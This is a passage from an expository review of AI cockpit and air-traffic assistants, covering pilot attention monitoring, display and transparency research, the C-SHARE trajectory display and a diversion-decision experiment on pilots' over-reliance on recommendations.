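FOCUS produced particularly annoying false alarms because its eye tracker repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading and at the localizer, which shows whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway. Red boxes stayed around both no matter how often pilots checked them. When a pilot really had neglected several instruments, several boxes appeared at once, which pilots said was overwhelming and left them unsure where to look first. This happened just after a simulated lightning strike, when they had the least attention to spare.

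Even an accurate monitor will raise many false alarms if real lapses are rare. Suppose a pilot has missed something important in one of every 100 checks the software makes. If the software catches 90% of these lapses and wrongly raises an alert in 5% of the other checks, only about 15% of its alerts will be genuine. Pilots who learn this will start to ignore the alerts.

Checking whether the neglected instrument matters at that moment prevents many unnecessary alerts. FETA's first version warned about an unread speed indicator even when the speed was perfect. Causse and colleagues report that Schwerd and Schulte (2024) substantially reduced unnecessary alerts of this kind, without losing the ability to detect poor monitoring, by using flight data to count a lapse in looking only if it was operationally relevant. HARVIS, another assistant from the Toulouse researchers, likewise prompts the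 pilot only if a parameter is abnormal and the pilot has not been looking at it properly.

Monitoring for drowsiness is closer to everyday use than any of this, perhaps because it requires inferring much less from the data. AIN (2025) reported in October that Honeywell had flown a pilot monitoring system on three of its own test aircraft and that an unnamed airline had been trying it on an Airbus A321 for 18 months. Hats and sunglasses did not interfere with it. Detection of sudden medical incapacitation was harder to validate because a simulator can't reproduce the condition well. AIN said the system might enter service after DARWIN, a European project on AI support for reduced crews, ends in 2026. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four DARWIN flights in May 2025, which test pilots flew in a four-seat aircraft and which included simulated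 emergencies.

Pilots may object to being watched even if the alarms are accurate. The complaints in the FOCUS trial were practical. None of the five pilots found the display of their own physiological data useful, and they had no time to look at it once the emergency began. But they were volunteers in a simulator, and their employers had no access to the recordings. A pilot on a scheduled flight has more to lose from a file showing that she looked away from the speed for nine seconds or that her heart raced during an approach. Pilots' unions in the United States have long opposed cockpit video recorders, partly because they worry that the recordings could be misused. Deleting gaze and heart data after each landing would address some of that concern, but engineers need those records to find out why a red box stayed on.

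## Showing the assistant's picture to the crew

An assistant that tracks the captain's plans and attention may still be little help if she can't follow what it is doing. On the Munich flight, she needs to know that the software has processed the latest weather reports and is preparing an arrival at Vienna, and how much fuel it predicts will remain on landing there. It can present this on a display, in speech or through an alert.

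### Displays, speech and alerts

| Channel | Speed | Precision | Cost in attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Quick to read, but may go unread for minutes | High: exact figures, positions and shapes | Takes the eyes off something else, at a moment the pilot chooses |
| Speech | Reaches a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but takes seconds to play | Good for a reason or a question, poor for a string of numbers | Competes with the radio and the other pilot, and the listener has to remember it |
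| Alert (a chime, a flashing light, a vibration) | Fastest to get noticed | Low: something needs attention | Interrupts whatever the pilot is doing |

Cockpits often combine channels. When a pump fails, a chime makes the pilots look at a screen, where a line of text names the pump.

Controllers still give many instructions only by voice, and pilots have to remember them or write them down. In *ATCion*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small display could help. Twelve pilots, from students to one with 1,300 hours in command, flew approaches and landings in a virtual-reality simulator of a light aircraft. On one flight they had only the radio. On the other two, each instruction also appeared just above the instrument panel, either as text or as icons with a few words underneath, and stayed there until the next one arrived. The icon for a go-around (an abandoned landing) follows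 the curved path that pilots know from their charts.

With the radio alone, pilots read back short instructions with 85% accuracy and long ones with 49%. With either the text or the icon display, this difference was no longer statistically significant. Pilots completely missed three instructions with the text, two with the radio alone and none with the icons. Neither display significantly changed how quickly they answered or how steadily they flew.

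Each flight contained only one long instruction, so the 49% comes from 12 readbacks. The icon panels also included words, so the study didn't cleanly compare pictures with text. A flight instructor in the group hardly looked at the icons. He said that the icons and the radio phrases felt like different languages, and that the icons didn't follow the order controllers use when they speak.

The displays were also never wrong, because Lyu and colleagues had scripted them. Each display appeared two seconds after the controller began speaking, so that pilots would treat the radio as the main source. Software that transcribed live radio calls would sometimes make mistakes, and a wrong altitude would stay on the display until the next instruction replaced it.

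### Weiser's objection to the copilot

Lyu and colleagues added a display to a conversation, whereas Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox, would have preferred a cockpit in which the pilot didn't need to converse with a computer at all. At an MIT Media Lab event on software agents in 1992, he objected to "copilot" as a metaphor for what computers should be. In his example, a computer designed as a copilot shouts at the pilot to go right and down to avoid a collision. Weiser wanted the cockpit to keep pilots so aware of their surroundings that they would no more hit another aircraft than "try to walk through a wall". He called his goal an "invisible computer", one that people use without paying attention to it.

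In *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, Litt (2025) revives this objection for current AI products. A HUD, or head-up display, is a transparent screen that overlays information such as the horizon and altitude on the pilot's view outside. Litt's everyday example is the spellchecker, which underlines a misspelled word without starting a conversation. He also describes using AI to build a visual display of a running program instead of asking an AI agent to fix a bug in it. The display helped him understand the program and spot problems beyond that bug.

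A map has an advantage over a spoken conclusion because a captain who can see the storms moving may notice something that the assistant's designers never thought to warn her about. But airliners use both of Weiser's options for collisions. A display shows nearby traffic, and a voice tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision may be less than a minute away.

Displays are also less suited to showing a plan or a disagreement, because much of the relevant information is what someone is thinking. If the captain and the assistant disagree about whether Munich will reopen, a map can show the forecast and her route, but not how long she is willing to wait. The assistant can ask her for a time limit. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) argues that a human and an AI working toward a shared goal will have to communicate their motivations and considerations to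 each other. The paper comes from JARVIS, a SESAR project developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, defends the metaphor. It describes a co-pilot as a partner that can converse, work toward shared goals and take over tasks when needed, but that remains under the pilot's direction. This undersells human first officers, who are trained to challenge the captain. The article also recommends considering software that monitors people unobtrusively, such as a spellchecker. The two camps seem to disagree more about the metaphor than about what designers should build.

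Litt also concedes that routine, predictable work may suit a virtual copilot, much as pilots leave straight and level flight to the autopilot. He would rather give human experts better instruments for extraordinary situations, such as landing in the Hudson River after a bird strike. That division is reasonable, but the crew that landed there in 2009 also relied on talking to others and to each other. The captain discussed possible runways with the controller and asked the first officer for ideas.

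### C-SHARE: one set of limits for controller and software

C-SHARE, a SESAR project on air traffic control that ended in 2013, tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. Its display extends what the controller can see, and its software can propose a solution on request. The project used ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for complex technical systems. The designer works out which limits the physical world and the rules place on the task, then displays those limits directly, so operators can see all the actions open to them instead of receiving a single answer.

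*Joint Human-Automation Cognition through a Shared Representation of 4D Trajectory Management*, by Klomp, van Paassen and colleagues, describes a display for air traffic controllers called the travel space. The project assumed that every flight would in future have an agreed path in space and time. If two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other, the controller adds a waypoint to one path. That aircraft then makes a detour, but it must still leave the controller's sector on time. The travel space shows where the waypoint can go.

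A detour makes the path longer, so the aircraft has to fly faster, and its maximum speed limits how far aside it can go. If A is the aircraft's position, F the exit point, W the new waypoint, T the time left and v the maximum ground speed, the waypoint is feasible when

distance(A, W) + distance(W, F) ≤ v × T

If we ignore wind and the room needed for turns, the points that satisfy this form an ellipse with A and F as its foci. Suppose the aircraft is 100 nautical miles from the exit and due there in 15 minutes, which requires 400 knots. If it can fly 10% faster, at 440 knots, the path can be up to 110 miles long. At its widest point, the ellipse extends √(55² − 50²) ≈ 23 miles to either side of the direct route.

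For each possible waypoint, the software then calculates whether the new path would bring the aircraft too close to another one at any time. In the prototype, waypoints that would cause a conflict form red zones, and the rest of the space is green. The controller clicks on a green point, and the software calculates the new path. If she asks the software for a proposal, it appears in the same space, and she can accept or reject it. Klomp and colleagues stress that the limits come from the work itself and are the same whether a person or a program places the waypoint. A controller who sees a proposed waypoint between two red zones can therefore see part of the reason for it.

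Seven aviation professionals tried an early version in 2012. They found it clear after some explanation, but wanted to know which aircraft was causing each red zone. They also preferred to see one to three proposals rather than five. The algorithm behind the proposals applied slightly different limits from those on the display, and the researchers had to explain the difference.

In *Experimental Evaluation of a Joint Cognitive System for 4D Trajectory Management*, Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2013) then ran two experiments with air traffic controllers (some still in training), other specialists and PhD students. Each experiment had 12 participants, most of whom took part in both. They used only the display in one experiment and could also ask for proposals in the other. Across 2,232 simulated flights, aircraft came too close to each other twice and entered a restricted area twice. The red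 zones did not take restricted areas into account, so a green waypoint could still send an aircraft through a restricted area.

The controllers liked the system least, and participants rated it lower when it included proposals. The controllers asked for 33 proposals and accepted about half, while the students asked for 120. Klomp and colleagues suggest that the proposals may not have matched how controllers solve such problems.

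Only four incidents occurred in 2,232 flights, but the experiments can't show how much the display helped because nobody handled the same traffic without it. The task was also easier than real air traffic control. All aircraft flew at one altitude, although controllers often separate traffic by height, and every aircraft followed its new path immediately and exactly.

The recordings also showed that participants often routed aircraft along the edge of the permitted space, which kept detours short but left little margin if anything else went wrong. Klomp (2023) examined this behaviour further in *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control*. Novices often used the display to choose a solution and frequently picked points near the border between safe and unsafe. Experts typically decided what to do first and used the display to check it. They also trusted the display less,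 probably because it marked as safe some tight solutions they knew to avoid. When Klomp added larger buffers around traffic and marked inefficient routes, the novices' solutions became as robust as the experts' had been in the earlier experiment.

A diversion display would need the same care. If it shaded green every airport the aircraft could reach with the legal minimum of fuel, a tired crew might treat an airport at the edge of the green area as a comfortable choice.

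The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *C-SHARE Final Project Report* (2013) described the system as a concept demonstrator and recommended adding altitude, streams of aircraft and problems that cross sector boundaries. Ten years later, Klomp still listed altitude and uncertainty as future work.

### How much of the software's reasoning to show

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that researchers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. "Seeing-through" transparency makes the technology disappear so that the operator notices only the task, which is what Weiser wanted. "Seeing-into" transparency makes the software's workings visible. The captain needs seeing-into transparency when the assistant draws a conclusion she can't check by looking at the map.

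The most common guide to seeing-into transparency is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model by Jessie Chen and colleagues. It has three levels, which roughly follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness. On the Munich flight, they might look like this:

- **Level 1, current state, goals and proposed actions:** "Preparing arrival at Vienna."
- **Level 2, reasoning and constraints:** "Salzburg excluded: storms expected at landing time."
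- **Level 3, projected outcome and uncertainty:** "Fuel on landing 2.9 tonnes, likely range 2.5 to 3.2."

Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues divide uncertainty into two kinds that call for different responses. If the fuel range is wide because the latest wind report is missing, the crew can ask for the report. If it is wide because thunderstorms are unpredictable, more data won't help much and the crew should plan for the low figure.

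More transparency often helps operators, but not always. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used Chen's model. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. In three experiments, operators judged the software's proposals more accurately when given more information about them. Only two experiments found that workload increased. In one, the researchers attributed the increase to the amount of text, and in the other, people's eyes rested longer on the displays. Operators responded faster in some experiments, at the same speed in another, and more slowly in one where they evaluated plans for several uncrewed vehicles.

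In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were not experts in the task. An exception is a set of experiments by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators. Operators found the work less complex and responded to faults faster when they were shown what individual automatic controllers were doing. Some of this information appeared beside the components on the existing displays. Operators also rated their own awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when the messages only named the failure. In a later experiment, one automated system ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. Operators performed no better overall with these displays and detected fewer deviations in the process. The extra screens may have drawn attention away from the plant, but the reason isn't certain because both the automation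 and the displays had changed.

Most such experiments add reasons to a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied the two separately. In 120 simulated missions, 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. One group had only the basic data. Another also had bar graphs of the software's scores, and a third could see how the software calculated each score. All the students received a recommendation in half the missions. The software sometimes missed a factor or miscalculated its effect.

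More information led to faster decisions and lower workload, but it made choices significantly more accurate only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations improved accuracy and speed, but they also made students worse at telling whether the software's information was correct. That would be a problem in a cockpit, where the pilot is there to catch such errors. However, the students were choosing between two vehicles and had up to a minute for each decision, which is very different from flying toward a storm.

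Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that high transparency, such as showing extra reasons, usually helps people use automation more accurately but can also make them more biased toward accepting its advice. They tested whether operators do better when they can choose how much to see. Given that choice, a captain could read the reasons for excluding Salzburg when she has a quiet minute and keep them hidden while she is on the radio.

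Showing the software's confidence has helped people less than showing its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which more transparency improved accuracy, speed and workload, but telling people whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested an imperfect aid in a simplified ship-collision task. People followed the aid more often and performed better if the instructions had explained which features of the situation it used, but confidence estimates beside each recommendation did not help. A captain can check a reason such as "storms expected at landing time" against the weather map, but a percentage alone gives her nothing to check.

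Even good explanations may help less under time pressure. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested transparency in a task where the situation kept changing, and found that it had no significant effect on any measure of performance. People did better with the automated aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone. This is only one experiment, but a cockpit is more like this task than like choosing between two vehicles on a still screen.

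EASA wants explanations to suit the user's task and the time available, and these experiments support that. An assistant should probably keep its current action visible, put a short reason beside any conclusion the crew might dispute, and show the full calculation only when a pilot asks for it.

### When to interrupt, and what silence means

A correct message can do harm if it comes at a bad moment. A pilot who hears a voice halfway through a checklist may lose her place and skip an item. The assistant therefore has to estimate when the crew will next be free and how long the message can wait.

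Suppose the aircraft has to turn toward Vienna by 14:10 to land with its required reserve. If the crew needs up to 15 minutes to work out a diversion, they have to learn by 13:55 that Munich has closed. At 13:40, the assistant can wait for a radio call to end, but at 13:54 it should interrupt. The 14:10 deadline comes from a fuel calculation, but the crew's next free moment is harder to predict because that requires intent inference, which is prone to error.

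Many messages don't need to interrupt the crew. The pilots and the controller who helped design ATCion sorted radio messages by priority. They wanted emergency messages shown directly in the pilot's line of sight, instructions and clearances at a fixed place in the cockpit, and general information somewhere less intrusive or in a brief notification. Airliners treat alerts similarly, holding back many of the less urgent ones during takeoff and landing.

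Airbus extends this restraint to normal operation with its "dark cockpit" rule. On the overhead panel, which contains the switches for systems such as fuel, hydraulics and electricity, the lights stay off when a system is working normally and its switch is in the usual position. A light means something has failed or somebody has changed a setting. Pilots can check dozens of systems at a glance, and a single amber light stands out.

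A dark panel is reassuring only if the lights work, so Airbus provides a switch that turns them all on for a test. Silence from an AI assistant is harder to check. If there is no warning about Vienna, the software may have examined the latest weather there and found nothing wrong. It may also have lost its data connection 20 minutes ago, or be unable to detect the problem. When the automation quietly corrected for ice on the wings, pilots got no warning, just as if nothing had been wrong.

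Designers can treat a lost input as a fault and turn on a light for it, which fits the dark cockpit rule. But crashed software can't report its own crash, so a separate monitor has to do it. A small line reading "Vienna weather checked 13:42" is another safeguard, because the time stops updating if the software crashes. However, the line takes up space even when nothing is wrong, and the crew still has to look at it. It also covers only data the assistant receives. If the assistant has no radio feed, the display should include "radio not monitored", or the captain may assume the assistant has accounted for the controller's latest forecast.

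## Supporting a decision before recommending one

Once an assistant can show the crew its weather data and fuel estimates, its designers have to decide whether it should also recommend an airport. A recommendation saves the crew work, but they then have to judge whether the software weighed the right factors. Designers can instead have the assistant help pilots earlier, while they collect facts and compare airports, and leave the conclusion to them.

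Pilots can also make poor diversion decisions without AI. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract after takeoff, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway. Zhang, Storath and colleagues cite the flight in *Resilience Through Appropriation* as a case where limiting an airline's costs conflicted with keeping the flight safe.

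### FOR-DEC and two directions of reasoning

Many airlines in Germany and other European countries train crews to make such decisions with a procedure called FOR-DEC. The letters stand for six steps, which might go like this on the Munich flight:

- **Facts:** Munich and Nuremberg are closed, and storms are moving east.
- **Options:** Vienna and Salzburg are within reach.
- **Risks and benefits:** Salzburg is closer but in the storms' path. Vienna takes more fuel and has the airline's mechanics.
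- **Decision:** Vienna.
- **Execution:** One pilot flies while the other enters the route and tells the controller and the airline.
- **Check:** The crew keeps watching the fuel and Vienna's weather, in case the choice stops being a good one.

The dash in the middle is a step in the procedure where the crew pauses before committing to a decision, because people under stress tend to jump to conclusions.

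A crew that follows these steps in order reasons forward, from the facts to a judgment. Reasoning backward means starting from a finished answer and looking for problems with it. Suppose an assistant recommends Salzburg, and it passes the crew's checks of runway length, current weather and fuel. To reject it, the crew has to think about where the storms will be in an hour, and nothing in the recommendation prompts them to do so. Backward reasoning can still work well if the person checking already has a good picture of the situation.

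Recommendation-centric support, which mainly gives people a finished recommendation, encourages them to reason backward from it. Continuous support is meant to help pilots reason forward by evaluating information throughout the flight, before they need to make a decision.

### Why pilots don't want to audit the software

The usual remedy for bad recommendations is trust calibration, helping users to accept the software's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Zhang, Storath and colleagues asked eight experienced pilots about this in interviews of about two hours. The pilots described a difficult diversion they had flown (or a simulator exercise, if they had never diverted) and then discussed two mock-ups. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other marked possible problems at the surrounding airports throughout the flight, without ranking them.

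Seven of the eight said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. They did not want to wonder whether it was correct while making a decision. When the researchers suggested that the software might be missing something, one pilot answered, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five would make their own decision before consulting it.

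Zhang and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction by looking at when the checking happens. The pilots were willing to compare the software's information with their own thinking, but not to audit it as a separate task in an emergency. They also started planning long before an emergency, by carrying extra fuel if the forecast was bad, keeping an alternate in mind and checking during the flight that it was still usable. A tool that appears only after something has gone wrong plays no part in this planning. Pilots would also get little practice using such a tool, since one of them had diverted only four or five times in 12 years.

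In the interviews, however, only two pilots preferred the unranked hints. Five preferred the ranked suggestions, partly because the ranking looked less cluttered. Five said they would rather have both. Nobody had flown with either mock-up, so the next step was an experiment.

### The diversion experiment

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. A tablet beside the simulator showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the flying time, remaining fuel, runway, weather and facilities for each. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

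| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Nothing | The table, with no AI evaluation |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table sorted by the software's score, with up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red | The same table, with highlights adjusted to the type of emergency |
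| Both | The table with highlights | The table with recommendations |

In the continuous version, the software might leave a 16-knot crosswind unhighlighted in normal flight but highlight it after an engine failure, when the aircraft is harder to control. This version never ranked the airports. In the two versions with recommendations, pilots could edit the ranking criteria and see how the ranking changed.

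Each pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order while thinking aloud. The pilots said which airport they chose but did not have to fly there. Four other pilots had discussed the scenarios with the researchers beforehand.

In the first scenario, an engine fails as the aircraft climbs out of Geneva on the way to London. The software favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large hub with excellent facilities, and the researchers expected pilots to agree. They put this scenario first to build some trust in the system. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle.

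In the second scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software favoured Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers had expected resistance, because the four pilots they had consulted wanted to stay in Europe and would have flown to Faro or back to Tenerife. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Casablanca without any AI evaluation, so the scenario provides little evidence of how recommendations influence choices.

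In the third scenario, a crew flying from Egypt to Hamburg learns about an hour before landing that a power cut has closed the airport for at least several hours. The software ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternate, has good ground connections for the passengers and had slightly better weather than Berlin. But every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and many crews will think of Hanover. The software had no data on this traffic. A pilot in the earlier interviews had faced the same situation and landed at an airport along the route, because waiting in a queue at Hanover could have used up the fuel he needed to go anywhere else.

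### How diverted traffic escapes the score

The "AI" in this experiment was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not a machine-learning model. It gives each airport a subscore for every criterion, multiplies each subscore by a weight and adds up the results:

S = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is how far the airport exceeds or misses criterion i, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Each subscore sᵢ is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments with different slopes. Falling short of a criterion costs more than exceeding it by the same amount gains. A simple function of this kind is

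s(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 3x if x < 0

The following numbers are invented, with margins scaled so that 0 means an airport just meets the criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Hanover: margin → subscore | Berlin: margin → subscore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel on arrival | 0.4 | +0.4 → 0.4 | +0.6 → 0.6 |
| Runway braking | 0.3 | +0.2 → 0.2 | −0.1 → −0.3 |
| Onward travel to Hamburg | 0.3 | +0.8 → 0.8 | +0.5 → 0.5 |
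| **Weighted total** | | **0.46** | **0.30** |

Hanover wins because its better braking and ground connections outweigh Berlin's advantage in fuel. The sum doesn't include traffic, so Hanover would score 0.46 even with 20 aircraft circling above the airport.

Adding traffic as a fourth criterion with a weight of 0.3 can reverse the ranking. If Hanover misses the traffic criterion by 0.5, its subscore is −1.5 and its total falls by 0.45, to 0.01. If Berlin meets it with a margin of 0.2, its total rises to 0.36.

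Including traffic in the score is not always enough. If traffic had a weight of only 0.05, Hanover would still win by about 0.39 to 0.31, because its good ground connections would make up for the lack of room to land. Some conditions should rule an airport out instead of lowering its score.

The highlights don't reveal the omission either. They explain only the scores for the criteria in the table, so a full airport can have a row with nothing marked. Editing the listed criteria won't show a pilot that one is missing. One participant suggested an extra column that pilots could fill in themselves, which would at least give them a place to record what they had heard on the radio.

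### Who thought of the traffic

Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic. If pilots asked about the traffic, or considered it but expected to be able to land, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of capacity. The test was therefore whether pilots thought of the traffic at all. They all knew from the briefing that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table.

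| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover and gave traffic as a reason | Risk of over-reliance relative to baseline (95% interval) | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 0.28 |

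The P value is the probability of seeing at least this large an increase if the version made no difference. Only recommendations on their own produced a statistically significant increase over the baseline, and the interval for their relative risk runs from slightly below 1, which would mean no harm, to 39. The interval includes 1 despite the significant P value because the two come from different methods, and the interval uses an approximation that works poorly with eight people per group. A strict correction for making three comparisons with the baseline would also lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the P value would be slightly above it.

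The evidence that continuous support causes less over-reliance than recommendations is weaker still. The counts were 4 and 6 out of 8, and the same test gives a P value of about 0.30. Comparing recommendations with the combined version gives about 0.16. The pattern fits the theory, but a difference of two or three pilots could easily be chance.

Seven baseline pilots avoided Hanover, but only five of them mentioned traffic. The other two preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as that it was closer. If we count only the pilots who gave traffic as a reason, the combined version did as well as the baseline.

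The software showed Berlin's braking conditions, "medium to good", in red, which probably pushed some pilots away from Berlin. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour and dismissed them or didn't mention them. Several pilots with highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway perfectly usable, and one said it had made her look at Hanover. If its thresholds are wrong, continuous support can therefore steer a decision without recommending anything.

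The think-aloud recordings are better evidence for the explanation based on reasoning. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. Still, this doesn't show which came first. A pilot inclined to think independently may both ignore recommendations and remember the traffic.

### Decision times

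The researchers expected recommendations to save time and lead to more errors, but pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with continuous support. The results also varied a lot between scenarios.

After the engine failure, all three AI versions were faster on average than the baseline. Recommendations alone saved 85 seconds (95% interval −4 to 174), continuous support saved 99 (10 to 188) and the combination saved 119 (30 to 208). The saving from recommendations alone was not significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.066), and neither were the differences among the three AI versions.

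In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone. The evidence for this difference is suggestive at best (confidence interval −6 to 170 seconds, P = 0.073). Zhang and colleagues call it significant because they also report results at a 10% threshold. The baseline pilots were about as fast as those with only one kind of support, since they mostly checked only the nearest airport. After the airport closure, when nobody was in a hurry, the version pilots used made no detectable difference to their decision time.

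The recordings suggest why the combination helped in the heart attack scenario. Several pilots had already used the table during normal flight to pick an airport in case they needed to land urgently. When the software recommended Casablanca, six of the eight pilots in the combined group took it as confirmation of what they already thought. Pilots who had only recommendations saw the same answer but had to check it from scratch.

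This advantage did not carry over well to the other scenarios. Pilots took several minutes to secure the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to get their bearings again. Preparation helps most when the emergency resembles the one the crew prepared for, but before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, and they instead needed an airport near Hamburg.

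Timing started when a pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, so the measured times exclude any time spent studying the table beforehand. That is reasonable if the crew has nothing else to do in cruise, but less so if the table distracts them from other tasks.

### What the pilots said afterwards

In the exit interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of a large amount of information as the greatest benefit. They included pilots in the baseline group, whose version had no AI evaluation. Several pilots pointed out that crews at some airlines fill in much the same table by hand as part of FOR-DEC. Much of the value of a diversion assistant may therefore come from putting the data in one place.

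Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who had used the combined version worried about reacting with "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Others saw no threat, since questioning systems is part of a pilot's job. All the pilots accepted the hints, although seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

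Only three pilots asked why the software had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen asked what its figures covered, for example whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. The captain on the Munich flight was similarly unsure whether the fuel estimate allowed for the detour over the Balkans. Clear labels would answer these questions better than an explanation of the scoring formula, which doesn't address them.

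Some pilots suggested that the software show its recommendation only after they had made their own decision. A captain compared this to crew resource management. If he names his preferred airport first, the first officer is likely to agree rather than point out a mistake.

These statements show what pilots found acceptable, not what improved their decisions. The experiment also didn't test the suggestion about delaying recommendations. It did test pilots in emergency scenarios, which is a strength because most experiments on AI-assisted decisions use simple tasks and people with no expertise in them. But 30 of the 32 pilots were first officers, and their median age was 31. Captains, who carry the final responsibility, might rely on such a tool differently. The pilots also lacked some of their usual charts and performance tools. Each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the emergency,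 so the experiment didn't test continuous support over hours of uneventful flight.

The study differed most from airline practice in that every pilot flew alone. Five of the eight baseline pilots thought of the traffic at Hanover on their own. In a two-person crew, only one pilot has to think of it and speak up. A second pilot might therefore have prevented many of the errors, but might also have agreed with the same recommendation.

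### From continuous to process-oriented support

Zhang and colleagues generalise from the experiment to process-oriented support, in which designers first find out which step of a decision people struggle with and then design the system to help with that step. For pilots, that step was gathering information. The system can still make recommendations, but toward the end, to confirm or challenge a judgment the user has already begun to form. Researchers have applied the same idea in hospitals, where the difficult step may be finding a tiny tumour in a huge image.

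*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) extends the approach to software that produces text. It describes an experiment in which people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One assistant, RecommendAI, proposed a set of funds with a short reason for each. The other, ExtendAI, first asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have missed.

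With ExtendAI, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and felt that the feedback fitted their own reasoning better. But RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and was easier to act on, and people were evenly split on which they preferred. Zhang and Reicherts conclude that help is probably most useful when people have a rough plan and are still weighing it. Earlier help can make them fixate on the software's answer, and if it comes much later, they may have already settled on their own.

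Writing out a plan would be a poor use of time for a captain flying over closed airports. However, airline crews already tell each other their intentions and reasons aloud, so an assistant that reliably processed this conversation could comment on the plan without anyone typing it. Choosing funds is also a calm task done alone, so the result is only a hint about what would work in a cockpit.

Zhang and Reicherts also say the diversion experiment showed that continuous hints reduced over-reliance, but a difference of 4 out of 8 versus 6 out of 8 is too weak to support a claim that strong.

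### COMBI and other diversion assistants

COMBI, the European prototype that proposes diversion airports and lets the crew question its choices, gives recommendations a larger role. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, it can identify up to three airports in under a minute, while a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find one. The two times aren't directly comparable, because COMBI's covers only the software's calculation, while the crew's includes collecting the facts and judging them. The crew still has to decide whether to accept COMBI's answer, and the diversion experiment suggests that this checking can use up much of the time saved.

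Before COMBI calculates anything, the pilots rank three goals, which the developers call intentions: passenger comfort, the airline's profit and the pilots' own "cognitive comfort" (keeping their mental load down). The software then looks for routes that serve the highest-ranked goal. Safety isn't negotiable, so the display shows it as a grey bar fixed at 100%. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2026) predicts that exchanging such high-level goals will make decisions better and faster.

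In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues compared three versions of the concept, based on EASA's levels. Six airline pilots talked through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in different kinds of bad weather.

- **Assistance (1B)** offered three routes that all served the pilot's first goal.
- **Cooperation (2A)** offered a single route for minor threats and three for other cases.
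- **Collaboration (2B)** offered two compromises. One spread the losses evenly over the two lower-ranked goals, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the first.

The pilots rated assistance as the most useful level, followed by collaboration and then cooperation, although the researchers had expected each level to improve on the one before. All three scored above 5 out of 10. Pilots liked having several options. They decided fastest with cooperation, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that they may have accepted the single route simply because it was there. If so, they were faster because they didn't compare options. Pilots also found "cognitive comfort" hard to interpret, which matters because a ranking of goals is useful only if the pilot understands each goal as the software defines it. The study used six pilots and a mock-up, so these results are impressions rather than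 measurements of decision quality.

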